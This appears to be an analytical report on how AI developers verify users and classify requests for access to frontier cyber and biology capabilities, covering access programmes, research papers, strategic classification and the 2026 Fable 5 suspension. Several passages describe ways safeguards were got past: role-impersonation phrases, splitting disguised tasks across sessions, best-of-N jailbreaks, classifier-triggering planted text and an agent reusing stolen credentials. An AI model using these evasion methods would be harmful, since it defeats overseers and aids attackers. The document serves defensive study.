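Allowing people to reapply also helps attackers. If an attacker had an independent 5 percent chance of approval at each review, 14 applications would give a 51 percent chance of at least one approval. With a two-day review and a seven-day wait before reapplying, 14 applications would take about four months. Reviewers can lower the attacker's chance considerably by comparing each application with earlier ones.

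In the example, only about 1 in 1,800 approved users is an attacker, but each approval lasts. After a single reviewer error, an attacker who makes 50 requests a day would send 10,000 under looser safeguards in a working year.

Account theft can let in more attackers than mistaken approvals do, and the model treats both groups as trusted users. If thieves take over 1 in 1,000 approved accounts in a year, they gain about 9 accounts, compared with the 5 that reviewers approved by mistake.

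Both companies therefore regulate how approved users log in. For Defense Access, organisations must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the secret strings that let software use an account) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they must stop using long-lived keys and use a login method that a fake website can't capture. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections.

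Anthropic relies on an organisation's word for many of these controls but enforces others in software. On its developer console, a group of users has no access until its settings meet the requirements. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its groups lose access until it is back within the limit.

OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical key whose secret can't be copied, so a thief needs the key itself. Existing users had until October 1, 2026 to comply. The rule also causes wrong denials, because someone who loses every login method and recovery key may permanently lose the account. Some honest users can't comply because employer-managed accounts can't use the security mode that individual access requires.

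A trusted user can still share the answers. On Anthropic's Team plans, an approval automatically covers every user, so an accountant at a small security company gets the same access as its analysts. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The company's own software can also make mistakes when verifying users. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, corrected it and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited the owners to reapply, but didn't promise to approve them. Some of these owners may have been wrongly given access in the first place, but any who were qualified lost it because of OpenAI's error.

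### Access passed on through a product

An approved company could pass its access on to thousands of strangers by building a chatbot on the model. Anthropic's approvals therefore cover only work on the approved company's own code and systems, and each service it offers to customers needs a separate approval.

The extra approval depends on how much control the customer gets. In a managed service, the approved company's staff run the model and review the finished report before sending it to the customer. In a "constrained product", customers use software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for both, but for constrained products only at the Defense Access level. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI bars approved users from extending Daybreak to customers and directs companies that want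 to do so to a partner programme.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to the model carries the greatest risk, because an attacker can try to steer it towards something harmful. Someone who receives only a suggested patch has no way to ask for an exploit. Claude Security, a scanning tool, uses Mythos 5 to search a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without letting the customer use Mythos for anything else.

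This removes much of the need to classify requests, since the customer can't write one. But a list of flaws is dual-use. If someone submitted code that another organisation runs, the suggested fix would show them where that organisation is vulnerable. The tool is meant for customers' own code, so its safety still depends on whether the customer owns what they submit.

### Who can't qualify

Independent researchers can reach only the lowest tier of either programme. A freelance penetration tester can use Anthropic's Defense Access to confirm that a vulnerability is real, but penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which is for organisations. On GPT-6.2 Astra, a freelancer with Daybreak Blue gets the same safeguards as an unverified user. Both companies also require a paid plan or account.

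Eligibility can also depend on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in some regions, and people there can't qualify however skilled they are. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists what may count against an organisation: the laws it operates under and the risk that someone could divert its access or compel it to hand that access over. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Governments can add their own exclusions, as the United States did in June 2026 when it excluded people by nationality.

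The companies intended these exclusions, so they aren't strictly wrong denials, but they have the same effect on a hospital. If its country is outside the programme, its security team has to work under the public safeguards while criminals in the same country look for jailbreaks or stolen accounts.

One reason to accept this is that a company can't check a registration number against a register it can't read or trust. Another is that a government that can force a firm to share its access could use a defensive tool for attacks. Wybitul recognises that relying on certificates could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue them, and suggests reviewing these researchers by hand until local authorities can provide an equivalent. He also warns that linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance, which could deter people who would otherwise qualify.

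### Teaching a model who may ask

Identifying users and their roles should be easier within a single company, because the login identifies each employee and personnel records list their role. The company can then tell its AI assistant the user's role and expect it to answer a question about salaries from the chief executive but not from an intern. The remaining uncertainty is whether the assistant applies the role correctly.

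Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained models to control access by role in two imaginary companies with 20 roles each. In one, the chief executive supervised everyone directly, and the other had a layer of managers. Senior roles inherited the permissions of the roles below them. The researchers sorted one set of questions from an existing public collection by role, and had a language model write another set to suit each job.

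They compared three methods: a small text classifier that decides whether to grant access, a larger language model that makes the same decision, and a language model that either answers the question or refuses it directly. Each test had 1,000 requests, half of them unauthorised. The table shows some of the results, averaged over both companies and three training runs.

| Model and method | Wrong grants, public questions | Wrong denials, public questions | Wrong grants, written questions | Wrong denials, written questions |
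|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT Base, small classifier | 18.3% | 5.5% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| RoBERTa Large, small classifier | 58.1% | 5.4% | 77.1% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, deciding access | 29.0% | 11.5% | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering or refusing | 25.8% | 19.5% | 31.2% | 5.3% |

None of these models is reliable enough to protect a company's payroll. The lowest rate of wrong grants was 18.3 percent, shown in the first row. Rates also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points when Llama 3.1 8B decided access to the written questions.

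The test was deliberately hard, since 300 of the 500 unauthorised requests came from employees with a real role who asked for something that role didn't allow. The best model rejected 82 percent of these requests on the public questions and 75 percent on the written ones. Nearly all the models rejected almost every request from a role that didn't exist at the company.

The models did much worse when given a corrupted role, such as "1..2" instead of "1.2". Depending on the model, they rejected only 28 to 67 percent of these requests. Ordinary software can reject an invalid role every time by comparing it with a list, so a company has little reason to leave this check to a language model.

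Employees can also lie in the message itself. When the researchers added phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this:" to unauthorised requests, a Llama model rejected about 70 percent of the requests, or 87 percent after training on similar tricks. When they trained the same model to refuse certain topics for everyone, such as weapons and politics, it refused more than 99 percent of the time. Judging a topic was evidently much easier for it than judging a topic and a role together.

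Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, enforce roles without retraining the model. They found that the same question produces different internal activations depending on the asker's department, and averaged these into a reference point for each department. The system measures how far the activations for a request are from the reference point for the user's department. It does not intervene if the distance is small, and refuses the request if it is large. In between, it pushes the activations towards that reference point and away from those of other departments, so that the model gives a narrower answer.

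Across three models, the system reduced the success rate of attempts to impersonate another role from around 90 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. Simply writing the access rules into the prompt reduced the rate to around 30 percent. Restricted terms also appeared less often in answers, though they were already rare without the system. The researchers assume that the login is secure, so their method does not protect against someone using a stolen account.

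### Withholding the ability itself

In all these designs, the model has learned the restricted material, and some mechanism has to keep it out of the model's answers. The alternative is to give unapproved users a model that never learned it. A company could train a separate model for each combination of permissions, leaving out the texts that combination doesn't cover, but training several frontier models would be extremely expensive.

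In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) get a similar result from one training run. They add a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network, alongside a large shared core. On virology text, the virology module is active and always learns, while the core learns only some of the time. On ordinary text, the core learns, occasionally with a random module switched on so that it can work with or without the modules.

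The company switches off the virology module for users without virology approval. With four modules, it can offer 16 combinations of abilities from the same model.

The researchers scored each version on a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means that the version predicts text about that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. In a small experiment with children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately trained models. On one topic it was meant to lack, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the separately trained models.

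Scores for missing topics stay well above zero because predicting any text relies heavily on general knowledge of language. The modular model again performed about as well as separate models in further tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Scores for missing topics fell as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but the largest commercial models are far bigger.

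Switching off a module was also harder to reverse than "unlearning", in which a developer trains a finished model further to remove specific knowledge. When the researchers briefly retrained both kinds of model on the missing subjects, the unlearned models regained most of what they had lost, while the modular model regained about as little as one that had never been trained on the texts. The researchers tested only about half a million tokens of retraining, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more.

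This design removes the errors that come from judging each request. If the module is off, a jailbreak or a series of innocent-looking questions can extract only what the core has learned. A news report about a computer virus can't trigger a false alarm, because no classifier screens it. The table shows the errors that remain.

| Error | Credential plus request classifier | Credential plus removable module |
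|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses a dangerous request | Unapproved user gets the answer | Doesn't arise |
| The classifier flags a harmless request | Unapproved user loses the answer | Doesn't arise |
| Reviewers reject a qualified person | Restricted requests refused | Whole subject weakened |
| Reviewers approve an attacker, or a thief takes an approved account | Restricted requests answered | Whole subject available |
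| The developer mislabels training text | May make the classifier less accurate | Ability can leak into the core |

The last row still involves classification, but of the training data instead of the user's request. Someone, or more likely another classifier, has to decide which of billions of documents are about virology. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their data, models trained separately scored 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to lack, because their training data included the unlabelled texts. The modular model scored 0.60. The researchers think once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

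Modules also can't separate uses that depend on the same knowledge, such as designing viruses for gene therapy and designing them for an attack. A doctor without approval would lose access to that knowledge, as an attacker would, and might see only a poor answer with no sign that anything was missing unless the company displayed a notice.

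## Deliberately changing the classifier's judgement

A classifier's judgement depends only on its signals, so someone who can change those signals can change their category without changing who they are or what they plan to do. People who want access to something restricted have a reason to try this, and a company that expects them to will set its rules differently, in a way that somewhat disadvantages everyone else.

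### Ways of misleading a classifier

The simplest way to change the classifier's judgement is to lie about who you are, as a 14-year-old does by entering an adult's date of birth. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in China who posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while using Claude to draft a specification for an anti-torpedo weapon. Using stolen credentials also works. One extortion group used a victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so its requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

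Someone can also imitate the signals of an allowed group. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school selects students on this basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Similarly, a teenager could keep mentioning a mortgage to a chatbot so that it classifies them as an adult.

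Users can also disguise a request's purpose. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong.

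Finally, an attacker can try to get someone else's harmless request flagged. Since Fable 5's classifiers also read files and search results, an outsider who controls some of that text might be able to cause a fallback for anyone whose assistant reads it. A wide safety margin makes this easier, because the text doesn't have to look very dangerous.

Changing the signals a classifier uses isn't always dishonest. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked may rewrite it in blander words, which corrects the classifier's mistake. A biologist may earn a certificate to qualify for access, which changes their actual qualifications as well as the signals.

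### When faking a signal is worth the cost

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change some features before being classified, but each change lowers Contestant's score. Contestant gets 1 for being accepted and −1 for being rejected, so changing features is worthwhile only if it leads to acceptance and lowers the score by less than 2. Jury scores by classifying people according to their original features, so it has to choose a rule that still works after people have responded to it.

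Suppose 1,000 people have true trust scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a company wants to give access only to the 400 who score 60 or more. Access is worth $20 to each person, and it costs them $1 to raise their apparent score by a point. If the threshold is 60, everyone with a true score between 40 and 60 can reach it for less than $20, so 200 people get access who shouldn't.

The company can anticipate this and set the threshold at 80. Someone with a true score of 59 would then have to spend $21 for access worth $20, so they wouldn't try. Someone with a true score of 65 could still get in, but would have to spend $15 to score 80.

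| Threshold | Restricted people who get in | Average cost of access for the 400 eligible people | Eligible people refused if they don't adjust their scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | $0 | 0 |
| 70 | 100 | $1.25 | 100 |
| 80 | 0 | $5 | 200 |
| 90 | 0 | $11.25 | 300 |

The last column matters for AI services because many honest users don't know that a classifier is judging them or how to satisfy it. At a threshold of 80, the rule works as described in the theory only if half of the eligible people adjust their scores. If they don't, the rule prevents 200 wrong grants but causes 200 wrong denials.

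The example also assumes that everyone values access equally. Anthropic expected attackers to be highly motivated to get around Fable 5's safeguards, since some of them could make money from cyberattacks. If access is worth $50 to an attacker, one with a true score of 59 can reach any threshold below 109, which is off the scale. Raising the threshold would lock out all the company's honest users before it stopped that attacker. The company would do better to make faking more expensive. At $3 a point, the same attacker could raise their score by less than 17 points, and a threshold of 77 would be enough.

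Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold is close to the best possible rule, and that a computer can find it efficiently from examples, when costs depend only on separate scores for where a person starts and where they end up. For costs in general, they prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable if P and NP differ, as a famous conjecture in computer science holds. The cost of rewording a plain-language request is hard to express mathematically, so the theory is a better guide to which way to shift the threshold than to how far.

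The researchers also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a link to malware may get past a filter, but the message no longer leads anyone to the malware. The researchers estimated how much each change would set spammers back in this way. Their classifier beat a standard one even when these estimates were substantially wrong and spammers gamed the classifier only a little. Jailbreaks can have a similar drawback, since disguising a question often makes the model's answer worse.

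Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust defence, since details can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. It seems like an easier defence because people can't aim at a threshold they don't know, but a chatbot gives them plenty of decisions to learn from, particularly if it announces each fallback.

### The burden on honest users

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the burden that a stricter rule places on the people it is supposed to accept. Their "social burden" is the minimum cost of being accepted, averaged over everyone who deserves to be, including those who choose not to bear it. The third column of the table above is a social burden.

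They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a stricter threshold that makes an institution more accurate against gaming also increases this burden. Past a certain point, a higher threshold hurts both sides. In the example, that point is 80, since a threshold of 90 keeps out no more restricted people and makes access harder to get for everyone who scores below 90.

Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice often lies between ignoring gaming and stopping as much of it as possible. Knowledge of how to game a system takes time to spread, as when self-published romance authors traded tips about Amazon's recommendations in private chat groups. An institution can therefore start with a low threshold and raise it gradually. Starting low is less suitable when wrongly granting permission even once could be catastrophic. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes how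 a developer can build this compromise into the classifier's training by trading accuracy against the effects on the people it judges.

The burden can also be greater for some groups than for others. If one group in the example has to pay $2 a point instead of $1, its average cost at a threshold of 80 rises from $5 to $10. Members with true scores between 60 and 70 would have to spend more than access is worth to them, so a quarter of the group's eligible people give up.

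Even if raising a score takes everyone the same effort, a group is worse off when its honest members look less trustworthy to begin with. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Using a simple model in which every point takes the same effort to gain, they showed that each increase in the lender's threshold widened the gap between the effort these two groups needed to qualify. Security researchers are in a similar position with a hacking classifier, because their ordinary work resembles an attack.

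### Checking claims instead of raising the threshold

A company can also check whether a signal is genuine. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds random audits to the model. Its example is a loan applicant for whom acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught in a lie is worth −1. The applicant can earn a real credential, which lowers their payoff by 0.6, or exaggerate their assets, which lowers it by 0.2.

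If the lender detects 5 percent of false claims, lying costs 0.2 plus 5 percent of 2, or 0.3. This is less than earning the credential costs, so the applicant lies. If the lender detects 40 percent, lying costs 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same when the lender detects 20 percent.

The lender can therefore keep using a signal that is informative but easy to fake, instead of ignoring it or demanding a higher score from everyone. A user's stated profession is also easy to fake, but it becomes useful to an AI company that sometimes asks for proof.

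Audits sometimes accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best amount of auditing is the least that deters lying, because further checks add false accusations without changing anyone's behaviour. Applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a 4 percent chance of losing 10 deters them as well as a 20 percent chance of losing 2. A company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks and severe penalties, such as permanent bans, while someone who weighs everyone's interests will prefer more checks and milder penalties.

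### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government intervened because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's classifiers. They could prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities, something the classifiers were supposed to prevent. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On June 12, three days after the launch, the government issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately.

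Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it took the fail-safe option and suspended both models for everyone. This wrongly denied American users access that the order allowed them to keep. Guessing nationality from payment details or internet addresses would have spared many of them, but it would also have let in some foreign nationals, in breach of the order.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of one. The company described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

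Anthropic argued that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company supported the government's power to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic's main evidence was that weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't already get from other models.

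This is a strong argument about the particular flaws in the report, which Anthropic had earlier described as minor and previously known, but it is weaker evidence about the method. A method that gets a model to reveal easy flaws might also get it to reveal hard ones that only a model of this class can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities, but its two posts don't describe trying it on code with harder flaws. A government that saw the classifiers fail within days of launch had some reason to wonder what else would get past them.

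Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

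The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique. By the logic of strategic classification, attackers will respond to the new classifier by trying other techniques, and the figure doesn't measure how well those would work.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so it's hard to judge whether the benefit justifies them. Anthropic's own account suggests the benefit may have been small, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws unless its own safeguards stop it. The extra false alarms are easier to justify if the technique could have revealed something worse, but Anthropic maintains that it didn't. Accepting them may also have been necessary to get the model back.

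### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as a minor jailbreak, which gets past the classifier but unlocks only requests within the safety margin or slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, such as one kind of exploit, so an attacker who needs several kinds of help must find several jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

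People can easily disagree about how these categories apply to a particular case, and the industry has no agreed way to settle such disagreements. So Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The version it proposed in June has four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
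| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Amazon's finding would score low for capability gain, if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high for ease of weaponization, since the method was apparently little more than a request to fix some code. The overall rating would depend on how the scale combines the four scores, which the proposal doesn't specify. If the scale averaged them, a useless trick that everyone knows could get the same rating as a powerful one that only specialists can find and use.

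All four criteria concern the attacker. None of them measures how many harmless requests a fix would block, so a company that uses the scale to decide how urgently to respond must still consider that separately.

Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how quickly to act. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it says it will begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also set up a programme where security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks for review.

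### What testers found before the launch

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that no safeguard was likely to be perfect, and that it aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreak slow and costly enough to catch before attackers could use it widely. The right test of that aim is how much time and skill a jailbreak takes.

For most of the tests, Anthropic wrote hacking tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not a lack of ability. The table shows the main results.

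| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack, but no reliable way to complete long tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |
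| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, none universal |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |

The clearest comparison between models comes from the automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. It could break a task into pieces and backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73 percent of the tasks on the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57 percent on Opus 4.8 and 5 percent on Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, so the result may not hold for a real attack.

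Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 says that its bug bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. But according to the system card, nearly all of the attempts were on a different model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was tested with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar but not identical probe. The probe is the low-compute first stage, which uses the model's internal activations.

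The 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself are much weaker evidence. If each had a 1 in 700 chance of success, all of them would still fail about 6 percent of the time. With those odds per attempt, an attacker with thousands of attempts could expect to get through.

Participants in both bounties also lacked some advantages that a real attacker might have. They couldn't attack the model through the API, which ruled out highly automated methods, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

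The results also depended heavily on the attackers' skill. An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute devised its own jailbreak and got answers to single hacking questions within hours. Public jailbreaks are a poor test of a new classifier because its developer can train it on them.

Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The Institute had made partial progress in about two days and was still working when the model launched. The Institute warned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

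At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it reported finding no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, but a lot with its weaker models.

This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of that period. Criminals may also have preferred models with looser safeguards. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and an attacker who disguises a request well enough to fool the classifier may go unnoticed afterwards too.

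### Biologists who concealed their location and purpose

The same September report describes five cases of biological research that worried Anthropic. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users got around regional access controls and hid the purpose of their research from the safeguards. Some of the work may have involved gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

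In one case in May 2026, a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic banned the accounts associated with the research. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

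The researchers used Anthropic's less capable models, not Fable 5, which blocks nearly all biology requests. Anthropic had designed the biology safeguards on its older models mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. A request from a trained scientist with a plausible grant application is much harder to judge, because it may look like ordinary research even to an expert.

Concealment makes such a request more suspicious, but how much more depends on what the user hid. Anyone in a blocked region has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are developing a vaccine or a weapon, so hiding it reveals little about their intentions. Hiding the purpose of the request is stronger evidence of bad intent, though a legitimate virologist might also do it after learning that an honest description gets refused.

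Suppose 90 percent of dangerous researchers and 30 percent of legitimate ones would disguise their purpose. Discovering a disguise would then triple the odds that a researcher is dangerous. If 1 in 100 researchers were dangerous, the chance that a disguised one is dangerous would still be only about 3 percent.

Anthropic didn't have to settle that question to close the accounts. The users had broken its regional rules, so they weren't entitled to access even if their research was harmless.

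## Finding and correcting wrong decisions afterwards

People wrongly denied access complain more often than people wrongly granted it, so operators hear about a larger share of their wrong denials than of their wrong grants. If they correct a classifier using only these complaints, most of the corrections will loosen it.

### What complaints leave out

In the earlier example of 1,000,000 accounts, the classifier wrongly restricts 45,000 adults and gives 10,000 minors the adult version. Suppose 20 percent of those adults complain, and parents report 1 percent of those minors. The operator then receives 90 reports of wrong denials for each report of a wrong grant, although the classifier makes only 4.5 wrong denials for each wrong grant.

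The table shows what could happen if the operator responds by raising the threshold.

| | Wrong denials | Wrong grants | All errors | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45,000 | 10,000 | 55,000 | 9,100 |
| After | 36,000 | 25,000 | 61,000 | 7,450 |

Reported errors fall by 18 percent while actual errors rise by 11 percent. Retraining on the reports would have a similar effect, because nearly all the new examples would be adults who looked like minors. Reviewing every flag doesn't solve this, because staff never see the cases the classifier missed.

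When a system wrongly grants someone access, other people sometimes report it. Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, received more than 760 submissions in the first three months. According to its *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the main themes were children who kept or regained accounts and platforms that seemed to ignore reports about these children. Some submissions concerned users aged 16 or over who had lost access, but the regulator saw no sign that this was a widespread problem.

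Parents who tried to report an account often struggled. Some platforms wanted proof that they were the child's parent, such as a lawyer's letter, but asked for less proof from parents vouching that a child was old enough.

A survey found many more wrong grants than complaints could have. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that 52.4 percent of 803 children aged 10 to 15 had an account on a restricted platform before the law took effect, and 42.1 percent had one three months later. Among those who still had accounts, 18.2 percent said an age check had got their age wrong, while only 4.1 percent said a parent had reported the account without result. The share of parents who didn't know about their child's recent social media use rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent.

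### Looking for the errors nobody reports

A random audit checks cases that the classifier allowed, whether or not anyone complained. In the example, the classifier treats 865,000 accounts as adult. If the operator picked 1,000 of them at random and verified each owner's age, it would find about 12 minors, enough for a rough estimate of the total. The ages would be hard to get because a minor is more likely than an adult to ignore a request for proof.

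Random audits work badly for rare dangers. The request classifier described earlier misses about one harmful request for every 2 million requests it screens, and reviewers can't read 2 million conversations to find it. They could review 1 in 10 of the requests that scored just below the threshold and 1 in 10,000 of the rest. To correct for the uneven sampling, each miss found in the first group would count as 10 and each miss found in the second as 10,000. The estimated total would be right on average, but a single miss found in the second group would raise it by 10,000.

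An operator can also plant test cases whose correct answers it already knows. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections the company adopted in May 2025 for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring software on the systems it pays outside researchers to attack. It knows these researchers are trying to get past the safeguards, so it can count how many of them the monitor misses. Planted cases can also expose a silent fault, such as the software library that garbled recordings before an age check. But they only measure performance against attacks the testers thought of.

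Delayed review uses a slower, more powerful classifier on conversations that have already ended. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the classifier can use more computing power than one that runs during the conversation. Delayed review can't take back a harmful answer, but the company can use it to decide whether to close an account and to find examples of what the first classifier missed.

Finding a wrong decision afterwards helps more when an attack takes longer. Anthropic assumed that a novice building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, finding the problem after a few days could still interrupt the work. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against someone who needed only a little help.

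### From a report to a new classifier

The 2025 report also explains how Anthropic repairs a classifier after learning of a jailbreak. To find jailbreaks, Anthropic offered outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal ones, with larger payments for those that worked on more questions and produced better answers. It also hired companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked API keys.

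Someone then has to decide whether a report is right and what to do about it. When the report describes a jailbreak, Anthropic considers how widely known it is, how good the answers it produces are and how a fix would affect legitimate users. Complaints about wrong denials need the same scrutiny, since an attacker could pose as a frustrated researcher to get the classifier loosened.

To repair the classifier, Anthropic adds many variations of the reported jailbreak, written by a language model, to the training data. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, but putting it into service could take days.

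To test the method, Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, trained a classifier on variations of the older half, and tried it on the newer half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Dividing the prompts by date was sensible, because a repaired classifier has to stop later attacks. But both halves came from the same red-teaming exercise, so the newer attacks probably resembled the older ones more than other people's attacks would.

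The repair also made the classifier worse at recognising harmless biology. Its false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse this by adding more examples of harmless advanced biology. A company can easily miss a regression like this if it tests only whether the jailbreak still works, so it needs to test each new version on both recorded attacks and harmless requests.

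Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for at most 1 day in every 5 to 10. If each repair took 5 days, a new jailbreak could become public at most once every 25 to 50 days. If repairs took 10 days, the limit would be once every 50 to 100 days. The estimate depends on how quickly people find jailbreaks and how quickly Anthropic fixes them, and it excludes jailbreaks that attackers keep private.

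Anthropic has since replaced the classifiers, but repairs still involve the same tradeoff. The classifier it added in July 2026 to stop Amazon's technique flagged more harmless coding, while the biology classifier it rewrote in August flagged fewer harmless requests. The larger change is that Anthropic can now examine more conversations afterwards. Business customers could previously have it discard their conversations immediately, which left nothing to review later.

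### Weak evidence across many requests

Some attacks are hard to recognise from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

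A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change the odds that an account belongs to an attacker. It is the probability of the observation if the account belongs to an attacker, divided by the probability if it doesn't. If the observations are independent, multiplying the starting odds by each observation's ratio gives the new odds.

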